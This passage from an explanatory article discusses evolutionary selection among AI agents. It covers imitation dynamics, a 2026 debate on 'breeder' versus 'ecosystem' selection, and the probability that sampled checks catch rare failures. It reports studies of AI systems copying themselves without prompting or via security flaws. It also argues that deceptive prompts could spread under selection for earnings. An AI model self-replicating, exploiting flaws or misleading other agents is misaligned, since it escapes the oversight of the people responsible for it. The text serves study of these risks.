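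Some of the omitted factors are easy to add. Under the Fermi rule, a user copies an equally satisfied peer half the time, which is implausible if switching takes effort. Subtracting a constant from β(π_*j* − π_*i*) in the formula makes copying less likely. If the constant is 2.9, users copy an equally satisfied peer 5% of the time, and small payoff differences change the population about one fifth as fast. Mutation then has a larger relative effect, which pulls the Collective share towards 50%.

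Willis and colleagues' runs at β = 0.25 suggest how large this effect could be, because imitation there responds to payoffs about a quarter as strongly as at β = 1. In the Public Goods Game with groups of 64, the Collective share was 23% at β = 0.25 and 11% at β = 1. However, switching costs may also discourage spontaneous changes of assistant (mutation). If they reduced mutation by the same factor, the Collective share would hardly change.

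### Natural selection or breeding

In 2026, researchers debated in the journal *PNAS* whether selection among AI systems resembles natural selection or breeding by humans. *Evolvable AI*, the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that began the exchange, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper.

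The philosopher Maarten Boudry responded that today's AI systems are domesticated. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that whether selection makes AI selfish or dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Some developers already improve prompts and models through repeated variation and selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as domesticated evolution because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

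In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can also go wrong because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. Such copying could allow evolution to escape human control.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that selecting on behaviour alone carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did this for millennia without understanding genetics. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. So both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous and disagree mainly about how close it is.

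The experiments with language-model agents are all breeder scenarios in this sense, because the experimenter's program removes and copies the agents. They can show how breeding goes wrong, but not whether AI systems will escape it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, accuracy collapsed although nobody selected against it, which supports the claim that controlled selection can have unwanted effects. But anyone who checked a few answers would have noticed the collapse, so it is not an example of a rare, hidden failure.

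Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied in future does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is true only where nobody copies agents based on their results. If users copy the agents that earn the most, and a prompt leads an agent to earn more by misleading other agents, that prompt will spread whether or not the model has goals of its own.

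Imitation among users fits neither scenario neatly, because humans do all the copying but nobody chooses the traits of the population as a whole. Rana and Singh (2026) warn in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management.

Experimenters could study how much control breeding provides by adding inspection to the replacement rule. In the token market, for example, the program could check a sample of each agent's answers and remove agents that made mistakes. If an agent fails in a share *f* of cases, checking *n* independent cases finds at least one failure with probability

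1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

One check has a 90% chance of finding a failure in an agent that gets 90% of answers wrong, but 100 checks have less than a 10% chance of finding one in an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases.
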